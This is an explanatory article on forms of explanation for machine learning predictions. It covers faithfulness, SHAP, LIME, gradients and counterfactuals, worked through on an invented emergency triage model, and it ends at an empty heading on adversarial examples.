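# Forms of explanation for machine learning predictions: text, images, single-case explanations and examples

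## Black-box predictions and the forms an explanation can take

An explanation of a machine learning prediction is information that accompanies a model's output and helps a person understand how the model arrived at it. A doctor who receives a patient's risk score might also see a chart of the measurements that raised the score, a sentence giving a reason, a scan with some regions coloured in, or the records of patients with similar readings. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for producing such explanations. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) dates the field's origin to the 1980s and describes a recent revival that was already producing well over several hundred publications a year.

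### Trained models and black boxes

A trained model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) write this function as b in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. Its input x is a list of m features, which are recorded properties of the case, such as a patient's age. Its output b(x) is a label or a number. A learning algorithm produces b by fitting it to a training set of n past cases, each with its features and known outcome. The developers then run b on other cases whose outcomes they know and count how often it is right.

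Consider an invented triage model for an emergency department. It has two features, whether the patient is over 65 and whether the patient's blood oxygen is low, and it returns a risk of serious deterioration:

risk = 0.10 + 0.20 (if over 65) + 0.30 (if oxygen is low) + 0.20 (if both)

Two yes-or-no features allow four kinds of patient.

| | Oxygen normal | Oxygen low |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or under | 0.10 | 0.40 |
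| Over 65 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The hospital flags every patient who scores above 0.50, which requires both factors. A new patient with both factors scores 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80. The last 0.20 belongs to neither factor alone, which is a problem for any method that divides the score between them.

A model this small hardly needs explaining, but it is useful because anyone can check an explanation of it against the formula. Nobody can do that with a black box, a model whose route from input to output a person cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two possible reasons: the function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks are black boxes because they are so complex. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence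 (XAI)*, describe hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Publishing all of those numbers would not help anyone understand the model. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because it is secret, so disclosure might help a good deal.

How easy a model is to follow depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, even though trees and rules are generally considered readable.

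A post-hoc explanation is produced after a model is trained and doesn't make the model itself readable. Lipton notes that this lets developers keep an opaque model without losing accuracy. Researchers disagree about how often accuracy requires an opaque model. Speith reports the common assumption that readable models rarely match the accuracy of opaque ones. Rudin rejects this assumption for structured data, meaning tables of named measurements. She points out that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS does, but she grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. This evidence suggests that the case for using a black box with a post-hoc explanation is weakest for models like the triage model and strongest for image models.

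Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A local explanation covers one prediction for one input, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction between a single slide, or a region of it, and a whole cohort of patients. The table of four scores above is a global explanation of the triage model, and a note about the newly arrived patient would be a local one. People can sometimes follow a local explanation when a global one is too complex. For example, nobody can take in a huge decision tree at once, but a person can trace the path of a single case through it.

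### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the doctor sees the note "High risk because of low oxygen and a rapid heart rate" beside the patient's score. Heart rate is not an input to the triage model, so it played no part in the 0.80. The note is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it is not faithful, meaning that it does not correctly describe what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models and complained that many researchers blur it. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and an explanation for it, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

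Such notes can arise without any intent to deceive. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose moves in a game and a second model learned to put the strategy into words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given. That training did not require the explanations to describe how the first model chose its moves.

The mistake in Rudin's example is harder to catch because the explanation gets the predictions right. In her example, a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and has no access to race. Both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a substitute model built on race could reproduce most of the predictions. It would have high fidelity, which Guidotti and colleagues define as agreement between the outputs of the substitute and the black box. But "this person is high risk because they are black"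 would misdescribe how the original model made its prediction. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She claims only that COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond those correlations, and the question remains open because the tool is secret.

An explanation can also be faithful to the model and still sound wrong. Lipton describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the hospital data, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment, but it would have been dangerous to use the model to decide who needs treatment. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health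 care*, credit the discovery to the researchers' use of a readable model, which let them see the error and correct it. The explanation "lower risk because of asthma" was worth seeing because a doctor would find it absurd, but a method tuned to produce explanations that doctors like would tend to filter it out.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) also warns that end users may be unable to tell a description of the system's own decision process from an after-the-fact rationalisation.

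An explanation can improve users' decisions without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text model with a display that highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon favour the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility, or how much an explanation helps a user achieve a goal, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

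Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that strict faithfulness is out of reach for practical purposes, but they want to measure degrees of faithfulness so that researchers can call a method faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs.

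Rudin's argument is strongest against global explanations. Markus and colleagues split fidelity into soundness, whether the explanation is true of the model, and completeness, whether it contains enough to compute the output. "With normal oxygen this patient would have scored 0.30" is perfectly sound but very incomplete. A local explanation can be exactly true and still leave out most of the model, and the danger then is that readers will infer something false from it.

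### Two lists of post-hoc forms

Lipton's 2016 paper lists four common forms of post-hoc explanation:

- **Text explanations** justify an output in words.
- **Visualizations** are pictures of what a model has learned. In one case researchers altered images so as to excite chosen units of an image network, and dog faces appeared across the picture, probably because the network had trained on so many photographs of animals.
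- **Local explanations** describe what the output depends on in the neighbourhood of one input.
- **Explanations by example** present the cases that lie closest to the current one in the model's internal representation, much as doctors cite case studies in support of a treatment.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues keep all of these and add two more. Explanation by simplification builds a new, simpler model that imitates the trained one. Feature relevance scores each input variable for its effect on the output.

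The longer list covers more ground, and most methods fit somewhere in it, but many fit in several places. A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours the pixels of an image by their contribution to one prediction. It is a visual explanation because it is a picture, a local explanation because it concerns a single case, and a feature relevance explanation because it scores features. Lipton classes it under local explanations but not under visualization. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the black box around one case, is also hard to place. Markus and colleagues class it as an explanation by means of a model and note that Guidotti and colleagues class it with the methods that score features.

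Speith finds that surveys across the literature often present their categories as mutually exclusive when one method could belong to several, and that different surveys place the same method under different headings. He calls the scheme of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues a "mixed approach" because it sorts methods by several principles at the same level.

### Medium, scope and content

Both lists mix three ways of classifying explanations. Explanations can differ in medium (words, numbers or pictures), in scope (one case or all of them), and in content (scores for features, a changed input, or examples). "Visual" describes only the medium and "local" only the scope, so a heat map can be both.

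Several authors have separated some of these aspects of an explanation. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, record a method's scope separately from its output format, which may be numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed. Lists of formats still tend to mix content with media. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) lists feature weights, a natural-language rationale, a series of examples and visual displays as formats. Weights and examples are content that either language or pictures could communicate.

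Of the three, content matters most for testing an explanation. Here are three sentences that a hospital system might print for the triage patient:

- "Low oxygen contributed more to the score than age did."
- "With normal oxygen the score would have been 0.30."
- "The training data include five patients with the same readings, and four of them deteriorated."

All three claims are in words and local, but they need different checks. Checking the claim about contributions requires a rule for dividing up the score, including the 0.20 that the two factors produce jointly. Checking the claim about normal oxygen requires running the model once more. Checking the claim about past patients requires looking at the records, and that claim could be true even if the model did not use those patients in the way a reader would suppose.

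Sorted by the three questions, the main forms look like this.

| Form | Medium | Scope | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Numbers or a bar chart | One case | A score for each feature's part in the prediction |
| Heat map | Picture | One case | The same, with pixels as the features |
| Counterfactual | Words, numbers or a picture | One case | A changed input for which the model gives a different result |
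| Written reason | Words | Usually one case | Any of the contents in this table |
| Similar cases | Whatever the data are | One case | Training examples close to the input by a stated measure of distance |
| Influential examples | Whatever the data are | One case or the whole model | Training examples whose removal would change the prediction more than most |
| Prototypes and criticisms | Whatever the data are | A class or a whole data set | Examples chosen as representative, and examples that those represent badly |
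| Simplified model | Rules, a tree or a formula | One neighbourhood or all cases | A substitute for the black box |

Researchers disagree about how to classify counterfactuals. Markus and colleagues count them as explanations by example, since a counterfactual patient is also an instance, though an invented one. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists them separately from prototypes. Separating them seems better in medicine, because a similar case is a real patient whose outcome the hospital knows, while the outcome of an invented patient is unknown.

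### The clinician's question and the regulator's

The suitable form of explanation depends on what the reader has to decide. A clinician looking at the score of 0.80 has perhaps a minute to decide whether to act on it for this patient. Markus and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians wanted to see the features behind a prediction so that they could check whether the model had used appropriate ones. They add that clinicians must justify their decisions to colleagues and patients.

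The doctor also knows things that the model does not include. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must factor it in themselves, and many may not know that they have to. In the emergency department, the missing fact might be a chronic lung disease that keeps this patient's oxygen low on an ordinary day. A faithful explanation that cites low oxygen gives the doctor a reason to discount the flag, while the note about heart rate would lead her to check the wrong thing.

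A regulator instead asks whether the system is safe and lawful, and whether a person can contest a decision. Safety and lawfulness concern every patient the system will score, so an explanation for one patient is at most a sample. A truthful list of features is not enough either. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. It made no reference to ethnicity, but it inferred ethnicity from surnames and places of birth and lowered the chances of minority applicants. A faithful attribution for one rejected applicant might have shown "surname" and "place of birth", but somebody would still have had to compare outcomes across groups to establish the discrimination.

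The regulator again needs explanations of single cases if people are to contest decisions. Lipton proposes two conditions for an explanation to make a decision contestable. It must rest on propositions that could turn out to be false, and it must offer a way to challenge them and to change the decision if they are. "Blood oxygen is low" meets both conditions, because a nurse can repeat the measurement, and if the sensor had slipped, the score drops to 0.30 and the flag disappears. "The overall clinical picture is concerning" does not, because it gives the patient no specific claim to challenge.

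Even a successful challenge of that kind corrects an input but doesn't change the formula. Checking whether patients over 65 with low oxygen should get the additional 0.20 requires data on outcomes in many patients. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes any single explanation as a selective view of a model and warns that people draw conclusions beyond its scope without noticing. For example, a regulator might approve the triage model because one of its flags was well explained.

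## Scoring the inputs behind one prediction

A feature attribution explains the triage patient's score of 0.80 with two numbers, one for age and one for oxygen. Gradients, LIME and SHAP, three of the best-known methods, differ in how they handle the 0.20 that the two factors produce jointly, so they can give different numbers for the same patient's age and oxygen.

### Gradients

The gradient of a model at an input is the list of its slopes there. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when one feature rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define the plainest gradient explanation as this list and nothing more:

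score of feature i = ∂b/∂xᵢ, taken at the patient's own values

The triage formula is b = 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.30o + 0.20ao, where a is 1 for a patient over 65, o is 1 for low oxygen, and each is 0 otherwise. Its slope in a is 0.20 + 0.20o, which is 0.40 for this patient, and its slope in o is 0.30 + 0.20a, which is 0.50. A yes-or-no feature can't rise slightly, but the formula is a straight line in each feature with the other held fixed, so each slope equals the change in score when that feature goes from 0 to 1. With normal oxygen, this patient's score would be 0.50 lower.

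The two slopes add up to 0.90, but the patient scores only 0.70 more than someone with neither factor. Each slope includes the full joint effect of 0.20, so the sum counts it twice. Slopes correctly describe the effect of changing one input at a time, but they don't divide a score among the inputs.

On a curved model, the gradient can also greatly understate a feature's effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply and then levels off. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. A score based on that slope would make the feature look nearly irrelevant, although it accounts for the whole rise.

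Integrated gradients, a related method, fixes this by averaging the slope for each input along a straight path from a chosen reference to the actual case, then multiplying by the change in that input. For the function above, it recovers the full 0.993. For the triage patient, with a patient who has neither factor as the reference, the slope in age rises from 0.20 to 0.40 along the path and averages 0.30. The slope in oxygen averages 0.40, and the two scores add up to 0.70, as they should. The drawback is that someone has to choose the reference.

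### LIME

Gradients are no use for a model whose output moves in steps, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that only requires the ability to run the model. They called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It has four steps:

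1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, this means deleting random words.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Weight each copy z by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model g, with at most K features, that makes the weighted error Σ π(z) · (b(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

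The coefficients of g are the scores. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

The triage model allows only four kinds of patient, so all four can serve as the copies. If we weight them equally, the best linear fit is g = 0.05 + 0.30a + 0.40o. This predicts 0.75 for the patient instead of 0.80, and it is also off by 0.05 for the other three kinds, because a linear model cannot include the joint term.

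Halving a copy's weight for each feature that differs from the patient's moves the scores to about 0.33 for age and 0.43 for oxygen, and the fit then predicts 0.78. Cutting the weight to a tenth for each changed feature gives scores of 0.38 and 0.48. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the scores approach the slopes, 0.40 and 0.50. Neither the patient nor the model determines how wide the neighbourhood should be.

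For a real model, the copies are a random sample, so a second run can produce different scores. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns of this and adds that limiting the number of features may leave out a clinically relevant one. It also notes that LIME's scores don't add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and a baseline, so a reader can't check whether anything is missing.

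### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which produces scores that add up to the difference between the model's output for a patient and its expected output. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts with no information about the patient, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's score is its average change over every possible order.

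Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have the patient's values and a reference supplies the rest. With m features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Two features have two orderings. Here the reference is a patient with neither factor.

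| Order | Age adds | Oxygen adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Oxygen first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The joint 0.20 goes to whichever factor comes second, so averaging splits it equally. Lundberg and Lee defend the rule with a uniqueness theorem, which shows that only the Shapley rule meets three conditions. The base value and the scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. But the theorem takes v as given, and v depends on the reference.

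They also show that LIME's regression returns SHAP values if its weights come from a particular formula. That formula puts infinite weight on the copy with no features present and on the copy with all of them, which forces the fit to pass through 0.10 and 0.80. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, uses this regression. LIME's usual weights don't follow the formula. The equally weighted fit above matched SHAP's 0.30 and 0.40 only because the triage model has two features.

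### The reference population

The patient can instead be compared with a population. Suppose half of the department's patients are over 65 and one fifth have low oxygen, independently of each other. The average score is then 0.28. If only the patient's age is known, the expected score is 0.40. If only the oxygen is known, it is 0.60. Age therefore adds 0.12 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, an average of 0.16. Oxygen adds 0.32 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, an average of 0.36. The two averages add up to 0.52, the difference between the population's average score of 0.28 and the patient's score of 0.80.

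The score for age has fallen by almost half, although the patient and the model are the same. Half of the reference patients are also over 65, so being over 65 distinguishes this patient less. A different reference group can reverse the ranking. On a chest ward where nine in ten patients have low oxygen and one in five is over 65, age scores 0.31 and oxygen 0.04.

| Method | Reference or neighbourhood | Age | Oxygen |
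|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The patient alone | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Linear fit | All four kinds of patient, equal weights | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Linear fit | Weight halved for each changed feature | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| SHAP | A patient with neither factor | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | The emergency department's population | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| SHAP | The chest ward's population | 0.31 | 0.04 |

All six rows are correct. A display that reads "oxygen 0.36" is incomplete without "compared with the average patient in this department", as is a LIME score without a description of its neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey reach the same conclusion in general terms and propose a checklist so that researchers report these choices alongside the scores. The department's own patients seem the natural comparison for a triage doctor, since she is deciding whom to see first.

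The reference also has to supply values for the features that are still hidden, which causes trouble when features are correlated. Suppose the hospital also records heart rate, which the triage model doesn't use, and that patients have a rapid heart rate exactly when their oxygen is low. SHAP's marginal version fills in hidden features from the whole population, regardless of the known ones, so heart rate scores zero while age stays at 0.16 and oxygen at 0.36. The conditional version fills them in only from patients who match on the known features. A rapid heart rate then implies low oxygen, so age, oxygen and heart rate each score about 0.17.

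A feature that the model never reads would thus score as high as the two that it uses. For describing the model, the marginal version is clearly better here. But it may run the model on patients who don't exist, such as one with low oxygen and a normal heart rate, where nobody has tested the predictions. A dishonest developer can also exploit such inputs to hide a discriminatory rule. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, then assume independent features to make the calculation practical, which turns it into the marginal one. So "the SHAP value" reported in a paper without further detail may be either version.

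### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. Nearly all of them thought the sizes of scores could not be compared between methods. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down.

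The researchers then ran six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients) on models trained on four data sets. One model was a neural network trained on COMPAS data, with seven features for each of 4,937 defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other.

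The methods agreed less on a network that sorted news sentences by topic, with words as the features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words from each method, and for most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the words held the same position in both lists. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches of an image, but 0.001 between two gradient methods that score single pixels.

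Krishna and colleagues worry that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations. Sarpong and Commey reply that methods which compute different quantities should disagree, and some of the 2022 results support them. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value. But the plain gradient disagreed strongly with integrated gradients. One would expect this pattern if some methods measure slopes and others measure contributions relative to a reference.

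The two quantities differ even in a linear model. The gradient score for a feature is its coefficient w, while the SHAP score, if the features are independent, is w times the difference between the patient's value and the average. For a patient with exactly average blood pressure, a large coefficient gives blood pressure a high gradient score, but its SHAP score is zero. Both scores are correct, but a doctor who sees only a ranked list can't tell which one was used.

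In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreement between attributions of the same type to features that act jointly and features that are correlated. In the triage model, age and oxygen act jointly. Compared with a patient who has neither risk factor, being over 65 adds 0.20 alone, 0.40 when oxygen is already low, and 0.30 on average, and methods differ in which figure they report. *GRANITE* splits the cases into regions where the methods agree. Among patients with low oxygen, for example, being over 65 adds 0.40 by any of these methods. A doctor would probably find that statement more useful than any pair of scores in the table, though a complex model might need too many regions for anyone to read.

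Scores can also differ between runs of the same method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same model and the same case. In their opening example, a model refuses an applicant a loan with high confidence. One run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three inputs, while another ranks savings, checking-account status and credit history as the top three.

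Sampling produces these differences. Calculating one feature's score exactly requires 2^(m−1) sets of features, where m is the number of features. That is 32,768 sets for the 16 features in that data set, so the software tries only some of them. It also draws a small reference population, 100 cases in these experiments. For the triage patient, if half of each draw are over 65, oxygen scores 0.39 in a draw with 14 low-oxygen patients and 0.33 in a draw with 26. Oxygen still ranks above age because age scores much lower, but when many features have similar scores, their ranks can easily change.

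Hwang and colleagues found such instability across four data sets and several types of model, even for confident predictions. They couldn't fully control the sampling of feature sets, so they don't attribute the instability to the reference draw alone. Replacing the random draw with a few condensed typical cases made the scores steadier, but they could differ sharply from scores computed with the full training data. Repeating the calculation and reporting the spread is safer but slow. One run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

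The way a feature is recorded can also change its score. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict income from census data, then kept the model fixed while replacing exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 age bands. Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people each time, and measured how much each method's scores varied between runs when nothing had changed. KernelSHAP's score for age moved by more than this noise in all six set-ups, but LIME's did so in only two, partly because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. Depending on the set-up, 45 to 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP score for age while their predicted class stayed the same.

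Those percentages make the result look more alarming than it is. Patel proves that for KernelSHAP the procedure amounts to explaining the prediction for a person of a slightly different age against a population of slightly different ages, so the scores should change. The feature rankings hardly changed, with a median correlation above 0.979. He also used the same random draws for the exact and banded ages, whereas Hwang and colleagues redrew the reference population, which may be why their rankings were much less stable.

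*XALIGN* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing explanations, treats similar patterns across methods as evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the learned relationship is correct or causal. This evidence is weaker when the methods estimate the same quantity. Two of the paper's three methods, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, estimate Shapley values, so one would expect them to agree. On a heart-diagnosis data set in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), the SHAP variants had the same top ten features, while LIME ranked the features differently.

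*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explainers to the model's training objectives. This could make the model easier to explain consistently, but once developers have trained for agreement, it is no longer independent evidence that the scores are right.

In practice, people seem to settle conflicts between explanations informally. Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had encountered such conflicts in their work how they resolved them. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way of deciding, and two proposed measuring fidelity to the model. When the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations, 32% of the reasons given for preferring one were that it better matched intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

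### The asthma score and its cause

A faithful score could mislead users of the pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues (2015), which rated asthma patients as lower risk. Suppose all the pneumonia patients with asthma received intensive treatment and 5% died, while the others received ordinary care and 10% died. A model that has learned these rates predicts a risk of 0.05 for patients with asthma and 0.10 for those without. The gradient, LIME and SHAP all give asthma a score of −0.05 relative to a patient without it.

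The methods agree, the reference is explicit, and the score describes the model exactly, but it can't show the effect of changing treatment, because treatment isn't among the model's inputs. Suppose that 20% of the asthma patients would have died under ordinary care, twice the rate for patients without asthma under the same care. If the hospital sent these "low-risk" patients home, it would withdraw the treatment that had made them low-risk, and their risk of death would rise from 5% to 20%.

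Sarpong and Commey list causal misreadings they found in published papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. This can be false even of the model. SHAP gives the triage patient's oxygen a score of 0.40 or 0.36, depending on the reference, but normal oxygen would lower the prediction by 0.50. Applying the claim to the patient is riskier still, because an oxygen mask might bring the reading back to normal and the prediction down to 0.30 while the lung disease remained.

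The scores may not even reflect correlations in the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) used the best model for each of 81 data sets and compared SHAP and LIME scores with the direction and strength of each feature's relationship to the outcome. SHAP recovered the direction better on average, but on the worst data sets its agreement on strength fell to about 0.5. LIME's agreement on direction also fell to about 0.5, the same as guessing. This may be partly because equally good models can use different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and found different attributions.

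The case for attributions is that a faithful score can expose a pattern that makes a model dangerous. A doctor who saw −0.05 beside "asthma" would ask how the hospital had treated those patients. Ribeiro and colleagues give a real example. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test posts had the same pattern.

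This is better evidence for post-hoc attribution than the asthma case, since Caruana and colleagues found their pattern by inspecting a model that people can read directly. It's still unclear how often attributions would reveal such a flaw in practice. LIME limits the number of features it lists, so it might have left out asthma. A reviewer also has to look at the right patients. If one patient in ten had asthma, a reviewer who read 20 explanations at random would have about a 12% chance of seeing no asthma patients. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure called SP-LIME, which selects a small, varied set of cases for the reviewer to read.

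## Counterfactuals and rules for one prediction

A feature attribution divides the triage patient's score of 0.80 among the input features, but the doctor sees and acts on the flag, which appears only when the score is above 0.50. Counterfactuals and anchors explain the flag. A counterfactual is a changed input that removes the flag, and an anchor is a rule that almost always produces the flag when the input satisfies it.

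### The closest input with a different result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000. A counterfactual explanation gives new values for some features and the result the model would return if the others stayed the same. Ideally, it makes the smallest change that produces the desired result.

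To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, the software chooses a target score y′ and solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (b(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and d measures how far x′ is from x. In practice, the software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because a search can get stuck on a poor solution.

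The triage patient needs no search. Normal oxygen would lower her score to 0.30, and being 65 or under would lower it to 0.40, so either change removes the flag. Which one is closer depends on d, for which Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of its values from their median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies a lot. Suppose the patient is 75 with an oxygen saturation of 88%, "low" means below 92%, and the deviations are 15 years and 2 percentage points. Changing her age to 65 then adds 10/15 = 0.67 to the distance, while raising her saturation to 92% adds 4/2 = 2. The closest counterfactual is therefore a patient ten years younger, which doesn't help anyone treating her. The developers would have to hold age fixed to get the useful counterfactual, a saturation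 of 92%.

A poorly chosen distance can also produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distances, and race restricted to its two codes, the answers included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose real averages were 3.7 and 2.7. With the distance above, the answers changed only the exam scores and, for the two black students, race.

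### Six tests of a good counterfactual

Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, list six properties that researchers want from counterfactuals.

| Test | Requirement | The triage patient's two counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The model gives a different result | Both remove the flag |
| Close | The change is small by the chosen distance | Age is closer, at 0.67 against 2 |
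| Sparse | Few features change | Each changes one |
| Plausible | The changed input is realistic | Both describe common kinds of patient |
| Actionable | The person can make the change | Staff may be able to raise her oxygen, but nobody can lower her age |
| Diverse | Several counterfactuals differ from each other | They change different features |

Validity depends only on the model's prediction, not on whether that prediction is correct. *iFlip* (2026), a paper on generating text counterfactuals, gives the example of a sentence about a company's lower profits "this quarter". Changing the phrase to "this sports quarter" changes the predicted topic from business to sports. The counterfactual is valid and sparse, but hardly plausible.

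The tests can also conflict. If a model uses both oxygen level and heart rate, and low oxygen always occurs with a rapid heart rate, a counterfactual that changes only the oxygen level is sparse but implausible. Changing the heart rate as well makes it more plausible but less sparse.

Scoring well on such measures doesn't mean people will like the explanation. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The ratings correlated only weakly with seven standard measures, including closeness and sparsity, and combining more measures didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings. With at most 30 counterfactuals per data set, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships and may have missed moderate ones. None of the seven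 measures assessed whether a person could make the suggested change.

That omission probably matters. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 20 crowd-workers preferred the closest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases. The researchers point out that users and model designers may disagree about how much effort a change takes. Their own model of how users choose predicted the preferred option with 84.37% accuracy.

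### Generated and real counterfactuals

The search above produces an invented patient. An alternative is to search the training data for the nearest real case with a different prediction, which researchers call the nearest unlike neighbour. This case is plausible by definition because it occurred. Poché and colleagues favour real examples for this reason, and argue that generative methods can't ensure plausibility for most high-dimensional data, such as images.

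It is hard to find a real case that is close enough. Suppose the hospital also records ten other yes-or-no facts about each patient, all independent and evenly split. The probability that a record matches our patient on age and all ten facts but shows normal oxygen is 0.5 × 0.8 / 2¹⁰, or about four in 10,000. With twenty such facts, it falls to one in 2.6 million. Real records cluster more than this, but the nearest unlike neighbour will usually differ in several features, and the doctor can't tell which of them removed the flag.

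A better measure of distance helps somewhat, though it can't find a similar patient if the hospital never treated one. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) counts two cases as close when many of the forest's trees sort them into the same final group, so differences that the model ignores matter less.

The search for a counterfactual can also fail. Liedeker and colleagues used a method that steers the search towards typical cases of the target class. It found a valid counterfactual for only 25 of 60 heart-disease test cases, and for fewer than half of the test cases in the other two data sets.

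### Adversarial examples

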